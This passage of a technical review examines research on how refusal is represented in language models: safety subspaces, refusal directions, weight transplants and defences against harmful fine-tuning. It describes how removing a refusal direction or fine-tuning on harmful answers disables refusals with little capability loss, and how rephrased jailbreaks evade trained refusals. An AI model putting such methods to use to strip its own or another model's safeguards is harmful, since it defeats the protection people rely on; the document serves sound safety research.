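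The activation experiment has a different limitation, which is that the overlap can be high even when the two sets of prompts are easy to separate. Suppose harmful prompts have activations near (5, 0) and mathematics prompts have activations near (−5, 0), with a little noise. The leading direction of both sets is (1, 0), so their overlap is 1, but the sign of the first coordinate separates the prompts perfectly. Centring each set first would not help, because it would remove the difference in means that separates them. The overlap is therefore weak evidence about whether a difference-in-means direction for refusal exists.

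Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions can control refusal in a particular model. They dispute the stronger claim that a subspace holds only safety and remains stable as training continues. Their results are good evidence that no large subspace of this kind exists, and that taking the leading directions of an alignment update would not find one. They do not rule out a smaller component or one that a different method would find.

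### Transplanting refusal

Copying weights from one model to another does not rely on large directions, because a copied matrix includes its small changes too. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training, using one pair based on Qwen and one based on Llama. They tested the hybrids on prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered, so any refusals had to come from the copied weights.

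Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part (MLP), which processes each token separately. Copying all the MLP weights transferred far more refusals than copying all the attention weights. Of 100 harmful prompts, the Qwen-based hybrid with copied MLP weights refused 61, and the one with copied attention weights refused 8. However, this model's MLP parts hold about seven times as many weights as its attention parts, and the comparison does not correct for size.

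The evidence for a particular location is weaker. Zong and colleagues divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and added them one at a time, each time choosing the block that produced the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. But on the 100 prompts, this block alone produced 13 refusals and layers 20 to 23 produced 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Copying both the attention and MLP weights in the second half of the Qwen-based network transferred 44 refusals, compared with 24 for the first half, which contains layers 8 to 11. In the Llama pair, the first half did at least as well as the second on all three sets of prompts.

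A block's effect also depends on which other blocks are present, so the effects of single blocks don't sum to the total effect. On one set of 30 prompts, six blocks produced 24 refusals, but adding the seventh reduced the number to 19.

The MLP transplant also made the Qwen-based hybrid refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the attention transplant. Zong and colleagues did not measure mathematics or other capabilities, so the experiment locates some weights that are sufficient for refusal but does not show that they are used only for refusal.

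### Methods that isolate a safety update

Several training methods try to isolate the useful part of a safety update. The simplest restricts the update to a few directions from the start. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) uses low-rank updates (LoRA) and only safety data to train models to refuse. It reports that this improves safety and preserves performance, and attributes the result to a safety subspace that is closer to orthogonal to the model's existing subspaces than those learned in other domains. That comparison is more informative than low overlap alone, because even two random 16-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions have an expected overlap of only 0.004.

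But LoRA does not always preserve capability. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, two stages of LoRA safety training cut Llama 3.1 8B's score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, from 67 to 17 per cent. Training all the weights in the same two stages left the score at 43 per cent.

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) restore refusals after fine-tuning by adding part of a "safety vector" to the fine-tuned model. They get this vector by training a safe model on 500 harmful answers and reversing the resulting weight change. To choose which part to add, they run 128 harmful requests with refusals through the safe model, find the leading directions of each layer's output, and project the vector onto these directions.

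After training on medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B refused only 11 per cent of AdvBench requests. The projected vector raised this to 99 per cent. The model's BLEU score, which measures how closely its medical answers matched the reference answers, fell only from 0.44 to 0.42. An existing method that adds the whole safety vector raised refusals to 91 per cent, but the BLEU score fell to 0.18.

Zhou and colleagues also applied their projection to an update from training on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

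| Llama 3.1 8B | Safety score on jailbreaks | GSM8K | BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.81 | 82.8 | 68.3 | 81.7 |
| With the full safety update | 0.92 | 81.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| With the projected update | 0.92 | 84.5 | 68.5 | 81.9 |

This is some of the best evidence that the safety benefit of an update can be separated from its drawbacks. The full update may be easy to improve on, though. Its BBH score fell by 48 points while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at 69.1, which looks more like a disrupted answer format than a loss of reasoning. Projecting the update onto a random subspace of the same size, or just shrinking it, would show whether the chosen directions matter. Zhou and colleagues use these benchmark scores, rather than a measured angle, to infer that their subspace is independent of capability.

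In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) use sparse autoencoders to look for the safety subspace. They select the autoencoder features whose average activity differs most between safe and unsafe responses, and start a LoRA update from the corresponding directions. In Gemma 2 9B, this raised the share of safe responses to 99.6 per cent, compared with 92.4 per cent for ordinary LoRA. The average score on four capability tests was 0.404, while ordinary LoRA scored 0.350 and the original model 0.411. In Gemma 2 2B, the capability score was 0.366, barely above ordinary LoRA's 0.362 and well below the original model's 0.431.

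A single difference in means provably can't recover a safety subspace with r > 1 dimensions, and its error is √(r − 1). This is because one vector spans only one dimension, so the result would hold even if the features did not overlap. Several differences in means, such as one for each type of harm, might recover more.

The experiments by Wang and colleagues also suggest that the subspace is useful as a starting point for training, rather than as a region that activations must stay in for the model to be safe. Harmfulness in Gemma 2 2B was 1.56 with ordinary LoRA and 1.17 when LoRA started from the subspace. Adding a penalty for activations outside the subspace raised it slightly, to 1.24. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training shifts the subspace. Ordinary LoRA starts its output matrix at zero, so part of the benefit may come from using a nonzero start. A random starting subspace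 of the same size would be a useful control.

### Methods that protect something else

Other methods avoid having to find a safety subspace. They identify what an update must leave alone, then let training use the remaining directions.

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to protect refusals during later fine-tuning. Its method, GuardSpace, collects the inputs that each layer receives on harmful prompts, then restricts the fine-tuning update to input directions absent from those inputs. For example, if a layer reads three numbers and the third is always zero on harmful prompts, fine-tuning can change the weights on the third number without altering the layer's output on those prompts. This preserves whatever the layer does with harmful prompts, so the method can be used without knowing which part of the computation causes refusal.

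GuardSpace also divides the original weights into more and less safety-relevant parts. It multiplies each weight matrix by the covariance of its inputs on harmful prompts, computes the singular value decomposition, freezes the leading components and starts the trainable update from the 128 components with the smallest singular values. Zhang and colleagues tested the two parts separately by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on mathematics data with 10 per cent unsafe examples.

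| Method | Harmful responses | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Weakest components only | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Restricted inputs only | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Both (GuardSpace) | 3.6% | 28.0% |

Restricting the inputs provided nearly all of GuardSpace's protection. Starting from the supposedly safety-irrelevant components did little on its own, which fits Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that dividing weights by their leading directions does not isolate safety. In Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K accuracy fell from 77.2 to 70.2 per cent under GuardSpace, about the same as under LoRA. The accuracy figures cover only the task being trained, so they don't show whether other capabilities suffered.

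The protection is also unlikely to be exact. Zhang and colleagues used 520 harmful prompts. At ten tokens each, these would supply 5,200 activations, more than the number of dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional layer. The prompts would then normally use every direction at least slightly. With 120 prompts instead of 520, the share of harmful responses was 24.8 per cent, so the method needs enough examples to cover the relevant inputs.

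*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* protects capability during safety training instead. It computes one loss gradient on up to 200 helpfulness examples and another on up to 200 truthfulness examples. At every training step, it subtracts the part of the safety gradient that lies in the plane spanned by these two gradients. To first order, the step then leaves both losses unchanged. The paper proves that, among steps of a given length that meet this condition, the projected one reduces the safety loss fastest. Like the angles in Young's theory of the alignment tax, this result is local and does not guarantee that benchmark scores will hold steady over a long training run.

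After supervised safety training followed by preference training, Llama 3.1 8B's IFEval score fell from 67.3 to 43.3 per cent without projection and to 57.7 per cent with it. But projection also reduced safety somewhat, lowering the score on StrongReject, a test of harmful requests, from 99.9 to 94.5, still far above the original 56.6. The result was better in Qwen 2.5 7B with preference training alone, where adding projection raised StrongReject from 63.6 to 72.6 and IFEval was almost unchanged.

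The paper's headline average makes the benefit look broader than it was. It averages the percentage changes on ten benchmarks, so small absolute changes count heavily on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions on which Llama initially scored only 1.9 per cent. In the two-stage training, projection raised Llama's average gain from 19.7 to 33.0 per cent. All of that increase came from SimpleQA, where projection raised accuracy only from 0.3 to 3.3 per cent. The improvement in IFEval is better evidence that the method preserves a substantial capability.

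### How both findings can be right

Ponkshe and colleagues studied the updates that ordinary training produces, whereas projection methods change those updates. Suppose a model has two weights. Its mathematics score depends only on the first, and its refusals depend equally on both. The gradient for refusals is (1, 1), so ordinary safety training changes both weights, and the cosine between its update and the mathematics direction is 0.71. Subtracting the part of the update along the mathematics direction leaves (0, 1), which increases refusals without affecting mathematics. If refusals depended only on the first weight, the subtraction would leave nothing.

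A safer way to train can therefore exist even when ordinary safety training overlaps with other training, and projection can help only if ordinary safety gradients sometimes interfere with capability. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to unwanted refusals. It finds that gradients from harmful examples are concentrated in a few directions, and removes those directions from the gradients of harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse. Part of this concentration may come from stock phrases in refusals, which would produce similar gradients even for different kinds of harm.

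The directions to avoid can also change during training. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, recomputing the capability gradients every five steps of preference training kept Qwen's SimpleQA score at 3.35 per cent, compared with 3.33 originally. Computing them only once left it at 1.50, no better than the 1.57 without projection. This supports Ponkshe and colleagues' doubts about a fixed subspace, although avoiding the current capability directions helped at each stage.

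Separation during one stage of training does not make refusals stable in the next. GuardSpace protects refusals only while the developer applies its restriction, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune without it. A more demanding test would be to train a model for safety with gradient projection, measure how much the finished update overlaps with a mathematics update, and then fine-tune the model in the ordinary way. If the overlap were lower than after standard safety training but refusals disappeared just as quickly, the method would have reduced the damage safety training does to other abilities without making refusals more durable.

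## Safety directions and CKA in the activations

Changes to a model's weights affect refusals only through the activations they produce. The activation comparison by Ponkshe and colleagues could miss a direction along which activations vary little. Taking the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts can reveal such a direction if the means differ along it, but the result also reflects any other differences between the two sets of prompts.

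### What leaks into a safety direction

Suppose harmfulness adds a vector of length 3 to a layer's activations, and a chemistry topic adds a perpendicular vector of length 2. If 60 per cent of the harmful prompts and 10 per cent of the harmless ones are about chemistry, the difference in means is

r = (3, 0) + (0.6 − 0.1) × (0, 2) = (3, 1)

The estimated harm direction has a cosine of 0.32 with the chemistry direction, although the true harm direction is at right angles to it. In 4,096 dimensions, that is 20 standard deviations from the zero expected for random directions, and using more prompts would not reduce it. Wording and format can affect the estimate in the same way, for instance if most harmful prompts are commands and most harmless ones are questions.

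Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, estimated refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B from five prompt configurations and found an average cosine similarity of 0.94 between the directions. The estimated direction therefore depends little on the particular prompts, but any confound shared by all five configurations would also raise the similarity.

One way to keep topic out of a safety direction is to use the same requests on both sides of the comparison. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed each of 520 harmful requests with a refusal and with a compliant reply, then averaged the difference in activations at the last token. However, every refusal had the same wording, so the direction also includes other differences between that text and the compliant replies, such as length and tone.

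They compared this safety direction with a reasoning direction, the difference between activations on correct and incorrect solutions. The correct solutions were reference answers and the model wrote the incorrect ones, so the reasoning direction would partly separate reference text from the model's own writing even if the model did not represent correctness at all.

After rescaling to even out the variance of the activations, the cosine between the two directions fell from positive to negative in later layers. In Qwen 2.5 3B it went from 0.47 at layer 0 to −0.23 at layer 30, and in the 7B model from 0.26 to −0.75 at layer 26. Chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.02 in both models. Zhu and colleagues conclude that improving reasoning moves activations away from safe behaviour. But the cosine would also be negative if the fixed refusal resembled the model's own style more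 than the compliant replies did. The rescaling adds uncertainty too, because it relies on 600 activations, which leave at least 1,449 of the 3B model's 2,048 dimensions with no measured variance, and it gives those dimensions the most weight.

### Several orthogonal directions

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked for the directions that safety training creates. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, then fitted a linear formula, Wx + b, that predicts each activation after training from x, the activation before training. A singular value decomposition of W − I, where I is the identity matrix, ranks the components of the shift by size. After supervised training, one component described most of the shift in each of the first ten layers. The number of components needed to describe most of the shift peaked around layer 20.

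These components are orthogonal by construction, so their orthogonality is not an empirical finding. Pan and colleagues also compared the first 100 components in each layer with a separately estimated refusal direction, and describe all the cosines as near zero. For a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the largest of the 100 cosines would typically be about 0.04. But if all 100 were 0.1, the refusal direction would lie entirely within the components' span. The sum of the squared cosines, which would be about 0.024 by chance, would therefore be more informative than the individual values.

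Another reason to expect small cosines is that the components Pan and colleagues used describe which activations trigger a shift rather than the shift's direction. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, a cue for harm and a signal for refusal, and training adds 0.8 times the cue to the signal. The component is then (1, 0) and the refusal direction is (0, 1), so their cosine is 0 even though training has made the cue drive refusal.

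The words that activate each component are better evidence that training created several distinct features. On an example jailbreak, the second component at layer 14 responded most to "Imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and the fifth responded to parts of the word "ChatGPT". The model had apparently learned to recognise jailbreaks by their wording as well as their harmfulness. Pan and colleagues tested this by having another language model rephrase harmful prompts without the words that contributed most to refusal. After safety training on 80 examples of each attack, the rephrased prompts still succeeded 42 per cent of the time, compared with at most 12 per cent for four other attacks.

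### Recognising harm without refusing

Huang and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues (2025), who distinguish a model's recognition of harm from its decision to refuse. Fine-tuning experiments show that the recognition of harm can remain readable when the model fails to refuse.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models then fulfilled 97 to 98 per cent of the harmful requests in a cybersecurity test. Yet a probe trained on each fine-tuned model's late-layer activations ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 97 per cent of the time. The harmful and harmless requests both came from a cybersecurity collection, so the probe is less likely to have been sorting them only by broad topic.

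Zhu and colleagues found much the same after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, coding and other reasoning. Harmful responses rose from 10 to 20 per cent in Qwen 2.5 3B and from 13 to 25 per cent in the 7B model, but a probe for harmful prompts remained about 98 per cent accurate in both. The probe's harmless prompts were general instructions, so differences in topic alone might explain much of its accuracy.

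A second probe, which predicted whether the model would refuse, fell to the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a failure of decision rather than perception. But at layer 18 of the original 3B model, the probe had been only slightly better than guessing, with 92.3 per cent accuracy against 91.7 per cent, a difference of about two prompts in 300. The fine-tuned models also wrote out their reasoning before 46 to 60 per cent of their answers, so they may have decided whether to refuse after the last prompt token, where the probe reads the activations.

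### Drift angles and refusals

The direction that represents harmfulness may rotate even if harmfulness can still be read from the activations. Tian and colleagues estimated this direction from 48 harmful and 48 harmless requests in five models. After harmful fine-tuning, it had rotated by an average of 54.4 degrees from the original. Their defence, SafeHold, limited the average rotation to 20.4 degrees. During fine-tuning, SafeHold keeps the model's first-word probabilities on eight harmful prompts close to their original values, and also trains the model to produce a complete refusal.

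Unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart. The largest turn was 72 degrees, in Llama 3.2 3B. This corresponds to a cosine of 0.31, so even there the new direction was far from random. Tian and colleagues could estimate how much of the smaller angle is noise by computing each direction twice, from separate halves of the prompts.

The models' order by angle does not match their order by behaviour. The table gives the average share of requests each model fulfilled on three tests of harmful coding.

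| Model | Version | Angle from original | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 0° | 59% |
| | Fine-tuned without defence | 69° | 95% |
| | Fine-tuned with SafeHold | 25° | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 0° | 66% |
| | Fine-tuned without defence | 72° | 92% |
| | Fine-tuned with SafeHold | 26° | 10% |

The models with SafeHold refused far more than the originals, although their safety directions had rotated. The angle between a model's safety direction and the original one measures how much the direction has changed, and such a change can make a model safer.

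The angle corresponds more closely to how an answer begins. Across the five models, the probability of opening with a refusal was 0.52 to 0.92 originally, 0.03 to 0.07 after undefended fine-tuning and 0.34 to 0.77 with SafeHold. But an initial refusal may not last. A version of Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B fine-tuned on harmful code gave harmful content for 22 of the 32 requests where its initial refusal probability was at least 0.9. A direction measured before the answer starts can't capture this failure.

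Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, followed the geometry throughout fine-tuning instead of only comparing the end points. They estimated a refusal subspace in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before and during training and computed

drift = 1 − (cos θ₁ + … + cos θₖ) / k

where θ₁ to θₖ are the principal angles between the original and current subspaces. For two random four-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions, the drift would be about 0.97. Over 1,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, it rose from 0 to 0.31, while the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled rose from 7 to 41 per cent.

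Anything that grows during training would correlate with this loss of safety, but Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also changed the drift directly. Their method trains small modules that edit the activations, and penalises the part of each edit that lies in the refusal subspace. Runs with similar drift had similar behaviour, even when one had trained for much longer:

| Training steps | Penalty weight | Drift | Harmful requests fulfilled |
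|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.07 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 9% |
| 200 | 0 | 0.13 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 17% |
| 700 | 0 | 0.25 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 27% |

Drift therefore predicted behaviour better than the length of training did. This is the strongest evidence here that the geometry contributes to the loss of refusals. However, the penalty may work by limiting how much the activations change overall. A penalty on another subspace that holds as much of the activations would test this.

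Such a control is especially important because the refusal subspace originally contained 83 per cent of the squared length of harmful activations, which had a cosine of 0.91 with their projections onto it. A random four-dimensional subspace would contain 0.1 per cent. The refusal subspace may include a large component common to all prompts, and measuring harmless activations in the same way would show whether it does.

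### The ratio of CKA distances

Zhu and colleagues used CKA to find the layers where fine-tuning affected harmful prompts most. They computed CKA between the original and fine-tuned models on 300 harmful prompts and on 300 harmless ones, then divided one distance by the other.

ratio = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts)

A ratio above 1 means that the arrangement of the harmful prompts changed more. The table shows selected layers, numbered from 0.

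| Model and layer | Distance, harmful prompts | Distance, harmless prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, layer 6 | 0.024 | 0.011 | 2.21 |
| 3B, layer 23 | 0.181 | 0.080 | 2.27 |
| 3B, layer 30 | 0.407 | 0.332 | 1.22 |
| 3B, layer 35 | 0.541 | 0.528 | 1.02 |
| 7B, layer 9 | 0.079 | 0.059 | 1.32 |
| 7B, layer 17 | 0.220 | 0.147 | 1.50 |
| 7B, layer 24 | 0.263 | 0.377 | 0.70 |

Zhu and colleagues identified layers 20 to 26 in the 3B model and 15 to 19 in the 7B model as the layers that determine whether the model refuses. In the 3B model, they dismissed similarly high ratios in layers 2 to 11 as noise because the harmful distances there were below 0.035. This is reasonable, since dividing two tiny numbers can give a large ratio. Subtracting the distances instead gives 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.101 at layer 23, which also favours the later layer. The choice is less clear in the 7B model, where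 layers 5, 6, 9 and 10 had ratios of 1.31 to 1.33 and harmful distances of 0.06 to 0.09. The selected layers had ratios of 1.25 to 1.50.

Small-sample bias would not cancel out of the ratio, even with 300 prompts in each set. If the activations before and after fine-tuning have the same effective number of dimensions D, the usual formula for CKA shrinks the distance by a factor of about 1 + D/300. Suppose D is 20 for the harmful prompts and 60 for the more varied harmless ones. Equal true distances would then give a ratio of 1.2/1.07, or about 1.13. That is similar to the ratios of 1.09 to 1.22 in the 3B model's layers 27 to 32, which Zhu and colleagues later added to their selection. Bias alone would produce the peak of 2.27 only if D were more than 400 for the harmless prompts, which is much less plausible.

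A difference in spread between the two sets could produce the peak more easily. Suppose activations have variance s in each of several directions, and fine-tuning adds an unrelated change with variance e in the same directions. The CKA distance, without small-sample bias, is

1 − CKA = e / (s + e)

If e is 0.1 for both sets, and s is 1 for the harmless prompts and 0.4 for the harmful ones, the distances are 0.09 and 0.20. Their ratio is 2.2, even though fine-tuning changed both sets equally. The harmful prompts may well have varied less, since they came from ten categories of forbidden request, with 30 in each, while the harmless ones were a random sample from about 52,000 general instructions.

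Debiased CKA would remove the first problem. To address the second, researchers could match each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar topic, length and form. They could also compare several harmless sets with one another to see how much the ratio varies when harm is not involved. Resampling the prompts would show whether the early peaks are noise. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B on the same kind of data, and its harmful responses did not increase. If the ratio had a similar peak in that model, the peak would not be a sign of weakened refusals.

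### Penalising movement along the safety direction

Zhu and colleagues tested their selection of layers by penalising movement along the safety direction during fine-tuning. In the 7B model, a penalty on layers 15 to 19 reduced harmful responses from 25 to 11 per cent, slightly below the original rate. Extending the penalty to layer 23 reduced them only to 19 per cent. This supports the choice of layers, although applying the penalty to randomly chosen groups of five layers would be a better comparison.

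The 3B model fits the theory less well. With no penalty, activations in layers 27 to 35 moved an average of 2.8 units away from refusal, and 20 per cent of responses were harmful. A penalty on layers 20 and 21 alone nearly doubled this movement, to 5.4 units, yet harmful responses fell to 14 per cent. Penalising layers 19 to 32 almost eliminated the movement and brought harmful responses back to the original 10 per cent.

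A comparison of individual prompts is also hard to interpret. Among prompts whose harmfulness score changed, the rank correlation between movement along the safety direction and the change in score was 0.48 in the 3B model and 0.28 in the 7B model. Zhu and colleagues conclude that prompts that moved further from refusal became more harmful. But they count movement towards refusal as positive, so a positive correlation would mean the opposite, unless they subtracted the new score from the old one.

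The written reasoning may explain part of the relationship. About 40 per cent of answers with written reasoning were harmful, compared with 2 to 4 per cent of those without it. In the 7B model, the penalty left the harmfulness of answers with reasoning almost unchanged but reduced the share of answers that included reasoning from 60 to 18 per cent. The penalty may therefore have restored refusals mainly by making the model reason first less often.

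### Predicting refusals in other models

The most direct test of prediction is Huang and colleagues' refusal-alignment score, which compares versions of the same model. They estimate a refusal direction in the official chat version from 11 harmful and 11 harmless prompts. They then run another version on harmful requests and jailbreaks, and average the cosine between its activations and this direction over a chosen range of layers. They convert the drop from the official version's average into a score from 0 to 100, using a scale calibrated on further versions with known behaviour.

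The score was tested on 18 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 2.5 7B, none of which had been used to calibrate it. Its correlation with the share of harmful requests that a version did not fulfil was 0.93, and the rank correlation was 0.85. The score correctly identified the safer version in 83 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Rankings within a family are less certain because each family had only six versions. For Gemma, the rank correlation was 0.77, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 1.

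The score has the same limitation as the angles Tian and colleagues measured. Every official version gets about 98, however often it refuses, and a version that becomes safer by moving away from the official one can lose points. One calibration version of Gemma had an average cosine of −0.026 on direct harmful requests, compared with 0.037 for the official version. Yet it fulfilled only 8 per cent of harmful requests, while the official version fulfilled 23 per cent.

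The high correlation makes the score useful for deciding which versions to test first. But the prediction may not depend on the refusal direction, because versions that have changed more in general may also refuse less. Huang and colleagues could check this by repeating the calculation with a direction unrelated to safety, such as the difference between French and English prompts.

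## Removal experiments in language models

A score based on the refusal direction can predict which versions of a model refuse, even if the direction plays no part in refusal. Removing the direction tests this. If the model still refuses, the direction was not necessary for refusal. Unlike the angle between two directions, removal also takes account of how later layers use the activations.

### Choosing a control

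The measured cost of a removal depends heavily on the control, as the invented scores in this table show.

| Direction removed | Harmful requests refused | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 70% |
| Random direction | 95% | 69% |
| Unrelated direction that disturbs the activations equally | 93% | 65% |
| Refusal direction | 20% | 64% |

Mathematics scores are 5 points lower after removing the refusal direction than after removing the random direction, but only 1 point lower than after removing the unrelated direction. Most of the loss therefore comes from disturbing the activations as much as this removal does, in any direction.

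Removing a random direction is a weak control because it removes so little of the activation. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction holds on average 1/4096 of the activation's squared length. If the refusal direction holds 4 per cent, removing it takes out about 160 times as much.

Another option is to estimate a direction in the same way from a model without safety training, as *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) did with base models. Removing the base model's direction from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B lowered its refusal rate on harmful prompts only from 98 to 87 per cent, whereas removing the chat model's own direction eliminated refusals. This suggests Gemma's refusals depend on something that later training added or moved. In a Qwen chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, however, removing the base direction was nearly as effective as removing the chat model's own, so training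 may have reused an existing direction.

### One direction with a low cost

Arditi and colleagues tested their altered chat models for general ability as well as refusal. On MMLU, GSM8K and ARC (a set of school science questions), all the models except Qwen 7B and Yi 34B stayed within the 99 per cent confidence intervals of their original scores.

Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell consistently. The largest model in each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 percentage points. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA's questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics that models refuse. If a model uses the same mechanism to reject a conspiracy theory and to refuse a harmful request, the lower score arguably reflects the removal of refusal rather than the loss of some other ability.

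Wei and colleagues (2024) removed a sparse set of safety-critical neurons and low-rank components from a model's weights. This weakened the model's safety behaviour but preserved its usefulness on other tasks.

Removing a direction does little damage to a model's other abilities partly because of how researchers choose the direction. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate for every layer and for several token positions, then selected one that controlled refusal and had little other effect on the model's behaviour. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) credits a similar filter, which rejects candidates whose removal changes the probabilities of the first word too much, with preserving the abilities of Llama 3.1 8B. When Wollschläger and colleagues applied Arditi's selection method to Qwen 2.5 7B, only one candidate passed.

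Finding one direction whose removal stops refusal with little damage to the model's other abilities shows that refusal can be removed selectively. The rejected candidate directions may also contribute to refusal, so this result does not show that everything the model uses for refusal is separate from its other abilities.

Researchers can also separate one kind of refusal from another. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) estimated a direction for false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request that looks harmful. With this direction removed, Llama 2 13B Chat answered 26.7 per cent of the hardest set of such requests, up from 5.5 per cent. The removal had little effect on refusals of harmful requests and changed general benchmark scores by less than one point.

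### How the cost depends on the estimate

Wollschläger and colleagues measured the side effects of removing two refusal directions from the same model. One was the usual difference in means, and they found the other by optimisation, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless prompts. The two directions were about equally effective at removing refusal in the three models below.

| Model and test | Intact | Difference in means removed | Optimised direction removed |
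|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, GSM8K | 81.7 | 80.2 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 58.1 | 55.5 | 58.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, TruthfulQA | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |

Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell by 7.5 points when one direction was removed and by 2.9 points when the other was. Across seven models, using the optimised direction made this drop 40 per cent smaller on average. The size of the drop therefore depends partly on how the direction is estimated, and not only on the behaviour being removed.

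The earlier chemistry example, in which the estimated harm direction was (3, 1) instead of the true (1, 0), shows how this can happen. A harmless chemistry question has the activation (0, 2). Removing the estimated direction changes it to (−0.6, 1.8), which weakens the chemistry signal by 10 per cent and adds a false signal along the harm axis. Removing the true direction would leave the activation unchanged.

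Even the smaller loss may be more than removing refusal requires. In Qwen 2.5 3B, strengthening the penalty reduced the side effects further with little change in how well the direction removed refusal, but past a certain strength the direction stopped working. Plotting the smallest capability loss found for each reduction in refusals would describe separability better than a single loss figure, although a better search might still find a direction that reduces capability less.

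### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They started from several perpendicular unit vectors, b₁ to bₙ, and combined them using weights that are never negative:

r = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ,  with every wᵢ ≥ 0

These combinations form a cone, which is a quarter of a plane for two vectors and one octant of a three-dimensional space for three. The cone excludes negative weights because reversing a refusal direction would work against refusal.

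Wollschläger and colleagues trained the vectors so that every direction in the cone would control refusal, then tested 256 random directions from each cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models tested. The least effective directions became weaker as the number of dimensions grew, and this happened sooner in smaller Qwen 2.5 models than in larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have room for more distinct refusal directions.

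Two directions that both control refusal can be at right angles. Two random directions from a five-dimensional cone have an average cosine of about 0.70, but any two vectors at its corners have a cosine of 0. A low cosine between two estimated safety directions is therefore weak evidence that they control different behaviours.

### Representational independence

Perpendicular directions can also affect one another. When Wollschläger and colleagues erased one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other weakened in later layers. They measured this at the last token of 128 harmful prompts.

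Even a linear layer can cause this. Suppose an activation has a value of 2 along direction a and 4 along the perpendicular direction b, and the next layer adds half of the b value to the a value. The a value normally becomes 4, but it stays at 2 if we erase the b value first.

In symbols, representational independence of two directions a and b requires that, for the activation x at every layer examined,

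cos(x, a) = cos(x with b erased, a)  and  cos(x, b) = cos(x with a erased, b)

The erasure applies at every layer, so the definition covers effects that build up as the activation passes through the network.

Two perpendicular directions, a and b, can narrowly fail this condition even when neither influences the other. Erasing b from an activation x leaves the component of x along a unchanged but makes x shorter, which raises its cosine with a. If x has a cosine of 0.3 with b, the increase is about 5 per cent. Comparing the components instead of the cosines would avoid this.

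Wollschläger and colleagues used a penalty for violating the condition to find several refusal directions that were nearly independent of the difference in means and of one another. They applied the penalty only to the first 90 per cent of layers, because applying it closer to the output constrained the model's answers too much. Each direction weakened refusal more than a random vector did, though the later ones had smaller effects.

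In Gemma 2 2B, erasing several of these directions together weakened refusal more than erasing one. Erasing several difference-in-means directions from different layers was no more effective than erasing one. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that multiple independent mechanisms produce refusal. This is plausible, but erasing more directions also disturbs the model more, and they trained all the directions on the same target answers. Their definition of independence also covers only how strongly the activations express each direction, not how the model uses it, so independent directions may feed into the same later computation.

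### Two kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) tested whether Gemma 2 9B refuses harmful requests by different means than it refuses questions about itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" (the developer's hidden instructions). At layer 20, they fitted two boundaries, one separating ordinary questions from harmful requests and the other separating ordinary questions from questions about the model. The directions perpendicular to these boundaries had a cosine of 0.252, or an angle of about 75 degrees.

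They then used a sparse autoencoder to remove the 250 features most associated with each kind of request.

| Features removed | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Associated with harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Associated with questions about the model | 95% | 35% |
| Random | 100% | 100% |

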